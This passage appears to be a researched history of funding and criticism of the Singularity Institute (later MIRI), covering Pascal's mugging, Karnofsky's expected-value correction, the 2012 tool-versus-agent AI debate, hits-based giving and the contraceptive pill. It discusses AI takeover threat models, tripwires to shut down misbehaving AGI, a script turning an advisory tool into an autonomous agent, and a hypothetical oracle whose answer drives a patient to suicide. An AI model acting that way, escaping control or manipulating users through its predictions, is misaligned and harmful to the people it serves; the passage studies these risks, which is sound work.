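*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* used a model like hers. It assumed a 10 percent risk from AI and supposed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30 percent of researchers to take safety seriously. Dividing 0.1 × 0.3 by $10 million gives a reduction in risk of 3 × 10^-9 per dollar. Multiplying this by seven billion people gives 21 expected lives per dollar, but the paper reported "a little over two expected lives". The result was so large that the author distrusted the whole model. This distrust was justified, since a tenfold error made no difference to the conclusion.

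### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger stops a passer-by, claims to have powers from outside this universe, and threatens to kill a vast number of people unless the passer-by hands over five dollars. The passer-by thinks the story is almost certainly false. But if it has probability p and the stranger names N victims, the expected number of deaths from refusing is p × N, and the stranger can always name a larger N. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward justifies a bet on God. Hardly anyone thinks the passer-by should pay, so either the calculation or the probability used in it must be wrong.

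The institute's supporters often made a similar argument to Karnofsky. They said that even if the institute's reasoning was weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that it would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success". He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging.

A related objection is that nobody knows how tiny the probability is. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replies to a critic who wrote that giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity's name since 2013, might reduce the risk from AI by 10^-17 or by 10^-65. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, a figure that allows for digital minds and the settlement of space, the first figure means 10^35 lives saved and the second practically none. The critic was right that nobody can tell such probabilities apart by looking at a charity. But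 10^-65 is an extraordinarily confident estimate. It implies that a trillion dollars spent equally well would reduce the risk by only 10^-56, and anyone who believed that would have to be virtually certain that research could not help.

The mugging objection does not apply to Salamon's estimate, because 7 percent is not a tiny chance. Her one-in-a-billion chance per dollar appears only when the total is split among millions of dollars, and a dollar given to a vaccine programme is also very unlikely to be the decisive one. Her estimate is weak because hardly any evidence supports its inputs.

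### Karnofsky's correction for weak estimates

In 2011, Karnofsky described a general way to treat such estimates in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, and also proposed it as a solution to Pascal's mugging. He argued that an estimate is evidence about a project's true value, and that a rough estimate is weak evidence. A donor should therefore combine it with a prior, which here is what the donor already believed about how much good projects usually do. He did not object to maximising expected value in principle.

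Suppose the true values of projects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An estimate X equals the true value plus a random error, which is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation e. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

corrected value = X × s² / (s² + e²).

If s = 1, most projects fall within a unit or two of zero. If a charity then claims to be worth 1,000 units, and the error in that estimate is also about 1,000, the corrected value is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001.

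| Estimate X | Typical error e | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

When the error grows in proportion to the claim, bigger claims are worth less, even if the estimate is unbiased. Projects truly worth 1,000 units are so rare under this prior that almost every estimate of 1,000 must come from an error. A mugger who names more victims therefore weakens the case for paying, if the extra victims make the estimate correspondingly less reliable. The last two rows show how a charity can avoid the correction by giving donors reason to think that the error is small.

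Cost-effectiveness estimates contained large errors even in fields with much better data than AI safety. In a follow-up post, GiveWell reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of these estimates for foreign aid, and argued for investigating charities critically rather than relying on formal estimates.

### Priors with heavier tails

The result in Karnofsky's example depends heavily on the bell curve. With s = 1, the curve makes a project worth 1,000 units about 10^217,000 times less likely than a project worth nothing. Nobody knows enough about philanthropy to be that sure. Karnofsky's later case for hits-based giving assumes that a few projects do far more good than the rest, which calls for a prior with heavier tails, one that makes extreme values less improbable.

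A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Let 99 percent of projects follow the old bell curve, and let 1 percent follow a much wider one with a standard deviation of 1,000. A charity again claims 1,000 units, with an error of 1,000. If it belongs to the wide group, the formula gives

1,000 × 1,000² / (1,000² + 1,000²) = 500.

The claim barely helps a donor tell which group the charity belongs to, since an error of that size could easily produce it in either case. The probability of the wide group therefore stays at about 0.9 percent, and the corrected value is roughly 0.009 × 500, or 4.5 units. This is less than 1/200 of the claim, but about 4,500 times the answer from the single bell curve. A donor with good reason to start at 10 percent for the wide group would get about 46 units.

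Under some priors, Karnofsky's formula still implies that one should pay the mugger. Several LessWrong commenters pointed out that if the probability of a hypothesis depends on how long it takes to describe, the probability falls far more slowly than the payoff grows, because 10^1,000 takes only two more digits to write than 10^10. The formula gives a good reason to discount rough estimates, but it solves Pascal's mugging only for people who already accept a prior with thin enough tails.

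### From a tiny chance to a substantial one

Karnofsky noted that both Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's president in 2010, rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success justifies a gift. He also noted that the institute's prominent representatives seemed to think people should give only if they considered it a strong organisation with strong arguments.

They claimed that the chance was substantial, as in Salamon's figure of 7 percent. Muehlhauser argued that an existential catastrophe was plausible within the century, that AI was probably the first such risk humanity would face, and that a Friendly AI could prevent all the others. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that no other problem came close in combining high stakes, possible points of leverage and so few people working on it.

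The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, offers a version of the calculation that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or distant descendants. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value an existing life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head, or about 5 percent of GDP a year if the risk is spread over two decades. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a 0.3 percent mortality risk from Covid-19. The calculation doesn't show how much a given sum would reduce the risk, so Jones needs a separate term in his model for the effect of spending.

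The same term decides whether a donation to a particular charity makes sense:

value of a gift = lives at stake × (risk without the gift − risk with it).

The number of lives at stake, whether seven billion or 10^16, is the same for every group that works on AI risk. It can give a donor a reason to look for something useful to fund, but only the difference a gift would make to the chance of success can favour one organisation over another. To estimate that difference, a donor needs evidence about the group's staff, past work and method.

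Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He wrote that if somebody started a more effective group that was just as flexible, the institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and best people. He thought reform would be easier than a fresh start, because the institute had already gathered money, attention and talent, and could do research that universities would find too strange. He also agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague. He thought it was well placed to carry out projects such as a scholarly wiki on AI risk, more outreach to young mathematicians through things like the Harry Potter story, and a list of the open problems in Friendly AI. The wiki and the outreach could win the institute readers and recruits, and the list would let outside mathematicians judge whether it was asking sensible questions.

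## Critics ask what the donations buy, 2010–2012

A donor who wanted to estimate what a gift to the Singularity Institute would change had to know what its staff did with the money and whether their work was any good. From 2010, several people tried to find out, and some published their findings.

### A journalist, a programmer and a former research director

The press mostly wrote about Kurzweil. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan attacked a long, friendly New York Times article about Kurzweil and his admirers in business, including Thiel and the founders of Google, who had helped Kurzweil set up Singularity University. Executives and investors paid as much as $25,000 for a course there. Horgan thought the article implied that the singularity deserved respect because successful people believed in it. He replied that he knew accomplished Catholics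 and Buddhists, but their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's claim that engineers can handle the brain's complexity because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. This weakens the case for copying the brain soon and for Kurzweil's hopes of a very long life. It doesn't apply to an AI that works on some other principle, which was what worried the Singularity Institute. Horgan ended by wondering whether Kurzweil repeated his predictions to sell books, lectures and health supplements. He offered no evidence of this, and admitted that Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" when the two debated at the 2008 Singularity Summit.

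In March 2010, on World of Weird Things, Greg Fish, the programmer who had complained about machines with magic inside, suggested that the institute pay for AI and medical research at universities, where the worst outcome would be a contribution to knowledge. In the Weird Things post *why you just can’t black box an a.i* (2012), he wrote that papers on Friendly AI soon treated the machine as a black box, with inputs, outputs and nothing specified in between. He explained that programmers sometimes do this on purpose. To test software that has to work with an AI, they replace the AI with a stand-in that returns fixed answers, but nobody can learn from the stand-in how the AI itself works. Fish thought that people who started from a black box could only train the machine like a pet. He also asked why a machine too clever for its makers to control would submit to a module they had attached to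 keep it friendly.

Fish was confident that anyone able to build an AI could diagram its logic and alter it as needed. Developers can't do that with today's large neural networks, so the idea that AI would be a black box was a better guess than he allowed. In a later Rantt article, *Why Silicon Valley Can’t “Disruptively” Vote Its Way To Digital Immortality*, he recalled that after a public quarrel with the institute's president, he received an invitation to an event where Thiel would speak. He did not go because he had a class on building AI systems.

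Ben Goertzel, the institute's former research director, knew it from the inside. In October 2010, after people influenced by the institute had written on his blog that they hoped his work would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody, he replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The scary idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this, so he put one together from conversations and online material:

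1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reached a certain level, it would be fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to stop, an event known as a "hard takeoff".
4. Unless the design was provably Friendly, a hard takeoff would probably lead to a machine that did not respect people's right to exist.

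Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he found only the first plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him, and he did not expect a hard takeoff until an AGI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because the proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of safety that nobody had. He proposed first building simple systems, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids, and studying how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an AI to watch over the others.

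This plan has the feedback that the institute's plan lacked. But Goertzel recognised that, if the third premise is true, an early system could get out of control before anyone had learned much from it. He was also defending his own project, but his complaint about the missing argument doesn't depend on his interests, since anybody could have refuted it by sending him a link to the argument.

Some of the institute's own readers had the same trouble. In 2010 a LessWrong user called XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which described the case for the institute as a castle in the air, a set of estimates that supported one another and that no third party had examined. XiXiDu asked why people such as Vinge, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not doing everything they could to warn the public, and why people gave considerable sums without any peer review. Yudkowsky,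 who was busy preparing for the Summit, replied that XiXiDu had not read enough to judge, and that scientists had no reason to review such long arguments because they would gain no prestige from it. He may have been right about scientists, but his answer left non-specialist donors with only the institute's word to rely on. One donor in the discussion, who had paid more than 3 percent of that year's operating costs, thought the institute would very likely fail but gave because no other group came close.

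### GiveWell's interviews

Karnofsky had already told GiveWell's readers in June 2010 that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, although he thought the risks of AI deserved serious discussion. In the comments under GiveWell's post that August, he objected that the arguments he heard for such charities seemed to work equally well whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved. He preferred projects that expected some visible result in the short or medium term, because their staff then risked being seen to fail.

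In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky was writing two popular books about rationality, and Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and the fellows were working on models of friendliness and on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. The staff put annual spending at about $500,000 and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Thiel. By those figures, Thiel provided 36 to 50 percent of the income. The tax filing for 2010 shows a higher total, and if all of Thiel's money arrived that year, it made up about a third of the contributions.

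Karnofsky then asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity. The staff answered that they "don't have immediate plans for more funding". They said that Vassar's panel needed money but might not belong to the institute, and that they were thinking about better living and working space. A team to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but the staff said they were still laying the groundwork.

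The *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* had closed weeks earlier. The campaign was not strictly inconsistent with the institute having no specific plans for more money, since donations could have paid for existing work, and the staff wanted a small surplus to hire good people when they met them. But the appeal had invited donors to think about the greatest benefit per dollar, and an extra dollar had no specific use. By January 2012 the institute's representatives had told Karnofsky that they could use more money after all. He wrote under GiveWell's post that they had shown no interest in explaining how.

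Karnofsky also asked for something impressive, such as a patent, a strong publication or a product that would sell. The staff said that Flare, the abandoned programming language, might have been impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. They were wary of products because knowledge that helped people build AGI could help somebody build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky thought they could safely sell something like speech recognition or translation software. The staff's view implied that the institute might have to keep its most useful discoveries secret, in which case donors could not tell whether it was being careful or unproductive.

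The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their most impressive supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn and asked to talk to him. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the edited transcript and the emails that followed. Tallinn credited the institute mainly with pointing out the problem. He said he knew little about its research output and that it seemed to have enough money for its current work. He wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it misbehaved.

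Karnofsky compared this to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease who wants a cure, whether or not the research also yields a product to sell. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, a third participant, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, objected. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off.

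Tallinn vouched, as a lifelong programmer, that the staff were very intelligent and understood the problem. He also quoted Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, as saying that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Both men had technical expertise, but they endorsed the staff and the warning without naming a research result as a basis for their confidence.

### Objection one: even a "Friendly" AGI would be dangerous

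Karnofsky published his full review on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

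In the first of his three objections to the institute's argument, Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built an AGI with what it believed to be a Friendly utility function, the rule by which the machine scores possible outcomes. He also supposed that it had a formal argument that the function was safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The programmers might have translated their values into mathematics incorrectly, or translated them correctly and failed to see that the values themselves would lead to catastrophe. The goal could also be right but the machine's picture of the world wrong, in a way that showed only after it had made large changes. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish mistaken security proofs after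 decades of practice. Karnofsky added that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before the world's safety depended on it.

Yudkowsky (2012) replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that he had never claimed a proof would guarantee safety. He wrote that an AI might work if its designers could prove that its goals would stay the same as it rewrote itself, but that it was certain to fail without any proofs. In his view, most of the safety would come from choosing the right thing to prove. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance, with 90 percent confidence, that a hundred capable people would miss something. He also argued that human wishes are complicated but that their complexity is finite.

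In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added more ways it could fail. For instance, an AI's values might change when it revised its basic concepts, or there might be no team altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI rather than one that made its members rulers of the universe. He thought the attempt was still worthwhile, because an AGI that nobody had tried to make Friendly would almost certainly be worse.

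The institute conceded the difficulty and disputed Karnofsky's estimate of a 90 percent risk, which he acknowledged he had not derived. But the institute didn't need a much lower figure. If an AGI without safeguards is almost certain to kill everyone, a theory that leaves a 90 percent risk still raises the chance of survival from nearly zero to 10 percent. The objection is serious only if there is a safer way to build an AGI, as Karnofsky thought.

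### Objection two: tools and agents

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps, his example of a tool, considers many routes, scores each of them and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would most increase some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A to the user with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so they could build even a very powerful AGI that only gave advice. People could inspect its reasoning, test its proposals and use it to study how to make an agent safe, which would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. It bothered him that the institute had published practically nothing on this possibility and seemed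 to assume that an AGI would be an agent.

Karnofsky had developed the idea in his emails with Tallinn, who objected that anyone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool what to do next and then did it. One of Tallinn's examples was a program that kept asking which data to send over the Internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected competing groups to connect their tools in this way, because waiting for a human to approve each step would waste time. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought a greedy or malicious owner would not bother with the institute's research on Friendliness, and a well-meaning owner would not need it.

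Yudkowsky replied mostly that the harmless-sounding parts of Karnofsky's tool would be hard to build. Karnofsky had sketched it as a few lines of code that tried every possible action and reported the best. But no computer can try every action, even for a Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took decades to show that twenty moves are enough to solve any position, and a machine that could find such results by itself would have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky counted four parts of the sketch as "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: understanding what the user wanted, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for a good plan and explaining it.

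If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may have no way to check that it would work. Rewarding the machine for explanations that people understand and that prove accurate may make things worse. In an example that Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers, with 99.999 percent reliability, that the patient will soon die. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

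Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Stability control in a car acts without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He argued that the institute had not been negligent to omit Karnofsky's tool-based solution, since Minsky, Good and Vinge had all thought about the dangers of AI without settling on it. Whichever design was best, he concluded, people would need specialists who could work out from an AI's mathematics what it would do in the world.

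Karnofsky tried again in the comments with an example based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He proposed that programmers take a practical approximation of AIXI and have it print its plan without carrying it out. They would question the program about the plan's consequences, adjust its goal until the plan looked safe, and only then act on the plan themselves. Once the program had produced good plans many times, they could let it do more on its own.

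Yudkowsky answered that the scheme failed at the first step. AIXI's goal is a function of the signals it receives, such as a reward or a camera image. It predicts those signals with a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what in those programs represents a patient, a disease or anything else. A user can therefore ask it to bring about a certain camera image, but not the state of affairs the image is supposed to show. He did not know how to solve this even in a toy universe made of a grid of cells, where the only goal was to make a certain moving pattern.

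This technical answer is good and specific enough for an outsider to check. It shows that Karnofsky's particular recipe would not work, but not that all advisory systems are as dangerous as agents, which Yudkowsky hadn't set out to prove. Another commenter pointed out that two well-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, thought tools were the most likely path. The institute conceded that it had written nothing clear on the subject before 2012, but disputed that tools were much safer. Neither side settled how much safer a system becomes when a human approves each step. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not got far in describing this precisely. Companies have since built agents on top of systems that at first only answered questions, much as Tallinn feared.

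### Objection three: the scenario is too specific

Karnofsky argued that the institute's work would matter only under several conditions, each of which he doubted. Somebody would have to build a general AI in a fairly sudden jump, before specialised programs had changed the world or people's understanding of AI. Its designers would have to set its goals separately from its abilities, and a theory written years earlier would have to fit it. With the software of the time, programmers could hardly separate intelligence from good behaviour. They judged IBM's quiz-playing program Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped people. Friendliness might turn out to be part of making an AI work at all. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to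 seem meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He was less troubled by the more common objections that AGI might be far off, might be less powerful than the institute thought, or might bargain with people instead of attacking them. If these had been the only doubts, he would have considered the institute's case strong.

Muehlhauser disputed that the case needed so many assumptions. He reduced it to four steps, none of which requires a machine that suddenly redesigns itself: machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what people like, there are ways to improve the odds that they will, and people should start on them now. Even without such a jump, computers might be so cheap and plentiful when the right software arrived that people could make ten billion copies of one AI. As for the theory becoming obsolete, the institute wanted a team of experts who could tell which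 research would remain useful as the field changed, rather than to develop one approach blindly.

This argument is better than the one Karnofsky criticised because it relies on fewer assumptions. But it also supports a wider range of projects, so a donor who accepted all four steps could equally fund Goertzel's experiments, university research or work on regulation. And if donations buy expertise in the whole problem, it is harder to say what mistakes would convince donors that the experts lack it.

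### Objections to the organisation

Karnofsky usually avoided judging a charity's staff, but thought he had to here because the institute wasn't following a proven model. He liked many of the people and considered them sincere. He doubted their competence, first because they had published an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering any of his three objections, and second because they lacked impressive endorsements. After watching Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Singularity Summits, he had the impression that both disagreed with the institute's central beliefs.

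He was probably right about Kurzweil. Goertzel also listed Kurzweil among the well-informed futurists who did not accept the scary idea, and Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil's own solution was to merge people with machines. Thiel's position is less clear. In the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, Thiel wanted research on how to make AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile" and called the staff very talented people working on the right problem. So his stated interest included Friendly AI as well as the conference. But in that quotation he didn't say that AI would be disastrous by default or that the institute's theory was the way to prevent it, which was what Karnofsky had asked for. Muehlhauser conceded the general point and said that, as far as he knew, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought the discussion of Friendly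 AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook was worth more than a celebrity's name.

Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but he thought that developing products would distract it from its mission. Forecasts about the next thirty years get feedback very slowly. He acknowledged, however, that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked on the same timescale and had still published peer-reviewed papers and won awards, which weakens the excuse that feedback is slow.

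Karnofsky also objected that staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, but said that good essays about basketball would not show that their author could play. He wanted the belief tested against achievements, and worried that people who held it would blame their critics' reasoning instead of improving their own arguments. Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found that rationality only weakly predicts success, and that inheriting a billion dollars would help more. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but conceded that they had often overestimated themselves and that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation.

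The Singularity Institute published little for its size and seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In its own record for 2011, it listed a Summit in New York with more than 900 people, a smaller one in Salt Lake City, two rationality camps, three websites and three chapters for an academic book. Muehlhauser said this was deliberate, because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and the institute first had to build a movement that could supply both. This explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the interview of February 2011, when the staff had no immediate plans for more money.

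In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, or 22 percent of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky called this a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and complained that the institute had never properly explained it in public. Muehlhauser conceded the point and said that two former employees had taken the money. In 2012 the institute won court judgments ordering them to repay all of it, and by July it had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts, which at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked regularly.

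### Money, management and the reforms

Karnofsky advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend grants later, and earmark it for that cause. He rejected the idea that a group deserved support because nobody else was working on the problem. He argued that withholding the money would help the institute's mission more than giving it, because the staff would then have a reason to improve.

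Karnofsky also said how the institute could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies if the executive director or a majority of the board had approved them for publication. He set this condition because he wanted the institute to choose its best answers and stand by them. New achievements or endorsements could also persuade him. If the institute convinced him that it was an outstanding opportunity, he would probably try to raise money for it. The replies by Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not convince him, and he attributed some of the remaining disagreement to deep differences in worldview. He changed his mind about the institute only years later.

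Most of the reforms had begun before Karnofsky's review. Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, and in a comment under the review he listed the changes made since that September.

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Very little news about its work | Monthly progress reports |
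| No list of its research problems | A long list with references |
| A broken donor database, or none | A comprehensive database |
| Almost no record of what each project cost | Detailed tracking, with a summary for the board |
| An accountant whose advice the staff ignored | Work with the accountant to put the advice into practice |

He said this showed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of competence. He also admitted that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, and that another staff member had felt the same. The institute continued to ask for money throughout 2011.

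Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that "money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things". The list of research problems had taken sixteen hours to write, and the progress reports and donor database had cost very little. Most of the reforms were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, a beginner's guide. When Muehlhauser telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky, who had read the same book in 2000, then explained that he had known he could not run an organisation, that the people he hoped would run the institute had not managed to either, and that donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser.

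Another commenter guessed that most charities with such weak management close early because "they don't find a Peter Thiel". That guess fits both sides of the dispute. Donors who asked few questions paid for years of poor management, but they also kept the institute running long enough for someone to fix the problems. Still, the cheapest reforms were available from the start, and a donor might have got them years earlier by making them a condition of a gift.

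A LessWrong user argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that the institute was damaging the credibility of its own cause. In February 2014 the user added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture and that its criticisms no longer applied. According to Timelines, Muehlhauser later got much of the credit for turning the institute around.

The research changed more slowly than the management. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and began to organise its technical work around workshops. One in November 2012 had produced some new mathematics about how a system can assign probabilities to logical statements, including statements about itself. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI, fifteen months after Muehlhauser had proposed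 doing so. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he wanted to do it as quickly as possible and might post the first draft on Facebook.

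## The case for paying for research that cannot be checked yet, 2010–2016

Better management let donors see what the Singularity Institute did with their money, but nobody could test a theory of Friendly AI that did not exist yet. Karnofsky, the institute's most careful critic, made the best argument for funding such work anyway in his April 2016 essay on hits-based giving. By then he was choosing grants for Open Philanthropy and no longer just advising small donors.

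### Ten grants and one success

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing, and one does good worth 100 times its cost. The funder has spent $10 million and produced $100 million worth of good, ten times the outlay, while failing nine times out of ten. In general,

return per dollar = share of grants that succeed × size of a success.

If a successful grant returns a hundred times its value, a funder who succeeds once in a hundred grants only breaks even, and one who succeeds once in a thousand loses 90 percent of the money.

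A funder cannot easily tell which of these situations it is in. If the true success rate is one in ten, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that the first ten grants all fail. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is 99 percent. Ten failures in a row are therefore less than three times as likely with the hopeless portfolio as with the excellent one. Even at the better rate, a funder needs 29 grants to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and some of these grants take decades to show results.

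Karnofsky accepted that this way of giving would look bad to outsiders. Open Philanthropy would sometimes side with a few experts against the rest, and it did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It would also back ideas that were popular among its staff's friends and almost nobody else. He lived with people from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and he thought he would lose some of his best ideas if he excluded friends' advice. He admitted that a funder like this might actually be overconfident and badly informed.

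His safeguards were mostly about conduct. Staff had to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and understand the main issues themselves. They also had to consider a grant's worst plausible result as well as its best. He thought it would be a bad sign if nobody with long experience of a subject agreed with them. He also distinguished a willingness to take risks from arrogance, by which he meant acting certain, jumping to conclusions, or deceiving people for the sake of the cause.

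This reasoning defends donors to the Singularity Institute against the complaint that most AI researchers ignored it. It doesn't excuse the institute's failure to set out its main argument clearly, which both Goertzel and Karnofsky criticised. The arithmetic also applies to a funder with many grants rather than to any one applicant. A charity that appeals to it is claiming to be the one in ten, and the other nine can make the same claim. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's explanations would not always be enough to convince readers who didn't already trust it. Most of the institute's smaller donors also had to rely on trust.

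In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published eight months after the essay, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would do a study counting the successes. The request was sensible because the argument depends on a success rate that nobody had measured.

### Katharine McCormick and the contraceptive pill

Karnofsky relied on history instead. His most vivid case was McCormick, who took charge of her late husband's $15 million estate in 1947 and wanted a contraceptive that women could control. PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* credits her with providing "almost every single dollar" for the pill's development, at a time when government, medical institutions and drug companies shunned contraceptive research. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger introduced her to the biologist Gregory Pincus. At their first meeting McCormick wrote him a cheque for $40,000,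 and she eventually gave about $2 million.

Pincus started from a published result. In 1937 three scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given the hormone progesterone to mated rabbits and found that the rabbits did not ovulate. Pincus's colleague Min-Chueh Chang repeated the experiment, and the project then went through a series of tests, which American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill* (2024) describes in detail.

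| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1951 | Progesterone for mated rabbits | The rabbits did not ovulate |
| From about 1952 | Progesterone for rats, which ovulate regularly, as women do | It took much larger doses by mouth than by injection |
| Early 1950s | Natural progesterone for thirty volunteers treated by the gynaecologist John Rock | Tests for ovulation contradicted one another, and each woman needed 300 to 400 milligrams a day |
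| By 1955 | Fifteen synthetic compounds for animals, then the best two for volunteers | Daily doses of 20 or 40 milligrams prevented ovulation |
| From April 1956 | Trials in Puerto Rico and later Haiti, with more than 15,000 women in all | The pill worked for women who took it as directed, but caused nausea, dizziness and headaches |

American regulators approved the pill in June 1960. Any of these tests could have stopped the project or changed its course, and the contradictory results from Rock's volunteers did lead Pincus to write to drug companies for something stronger. McCormick was well placed to follow the work because she had a biology degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and moved across the country to watch it and press for faster trials.

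The sources disagree about when McCormick began to pay. American Heritage puts the first meeting in early 1951, but concedes that nobody present wrote it down, and PBS dates it to 8 June 1953. Chang recorded the date of the first rabbit experiment as 21 April 1951. If PBS is right, McCormick's first cheque went to a team that had already confirmed the basic effect in animals, so she took a smaller risk than the usual story suggests. The drug company Searle had also paid for some of Pincus's earlier research and employed him as a consultant. Chemists at Searle and a Mexican firm, Syntex, supplied the two compounds that worked.

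Pincus made promises too, announcing at a conference in Tokyo in October 1955 that the team would "undoubtedly" reach its goal. Rock had refused to go because he thought the results were far from conclusive. According to American Heritage, the announcement secured the money for the big trials. Unlike the Singularity Institute, Pincus had to start testing his claim within a year, by giving women the pill and seeing whether they became pregnant.

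The pill's success also brought harms that the tests had missed. The Scientist reports that critics said the Puerto Rican women had been used as guinea pigs, although the trial staff said they warned each volunteer of possible harm. In 1966 a British study found that women on the pill were about nine times as likely to go to hospital with blood clots, though the risk to any one woman remained small.

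### Robert Goddard's rockets

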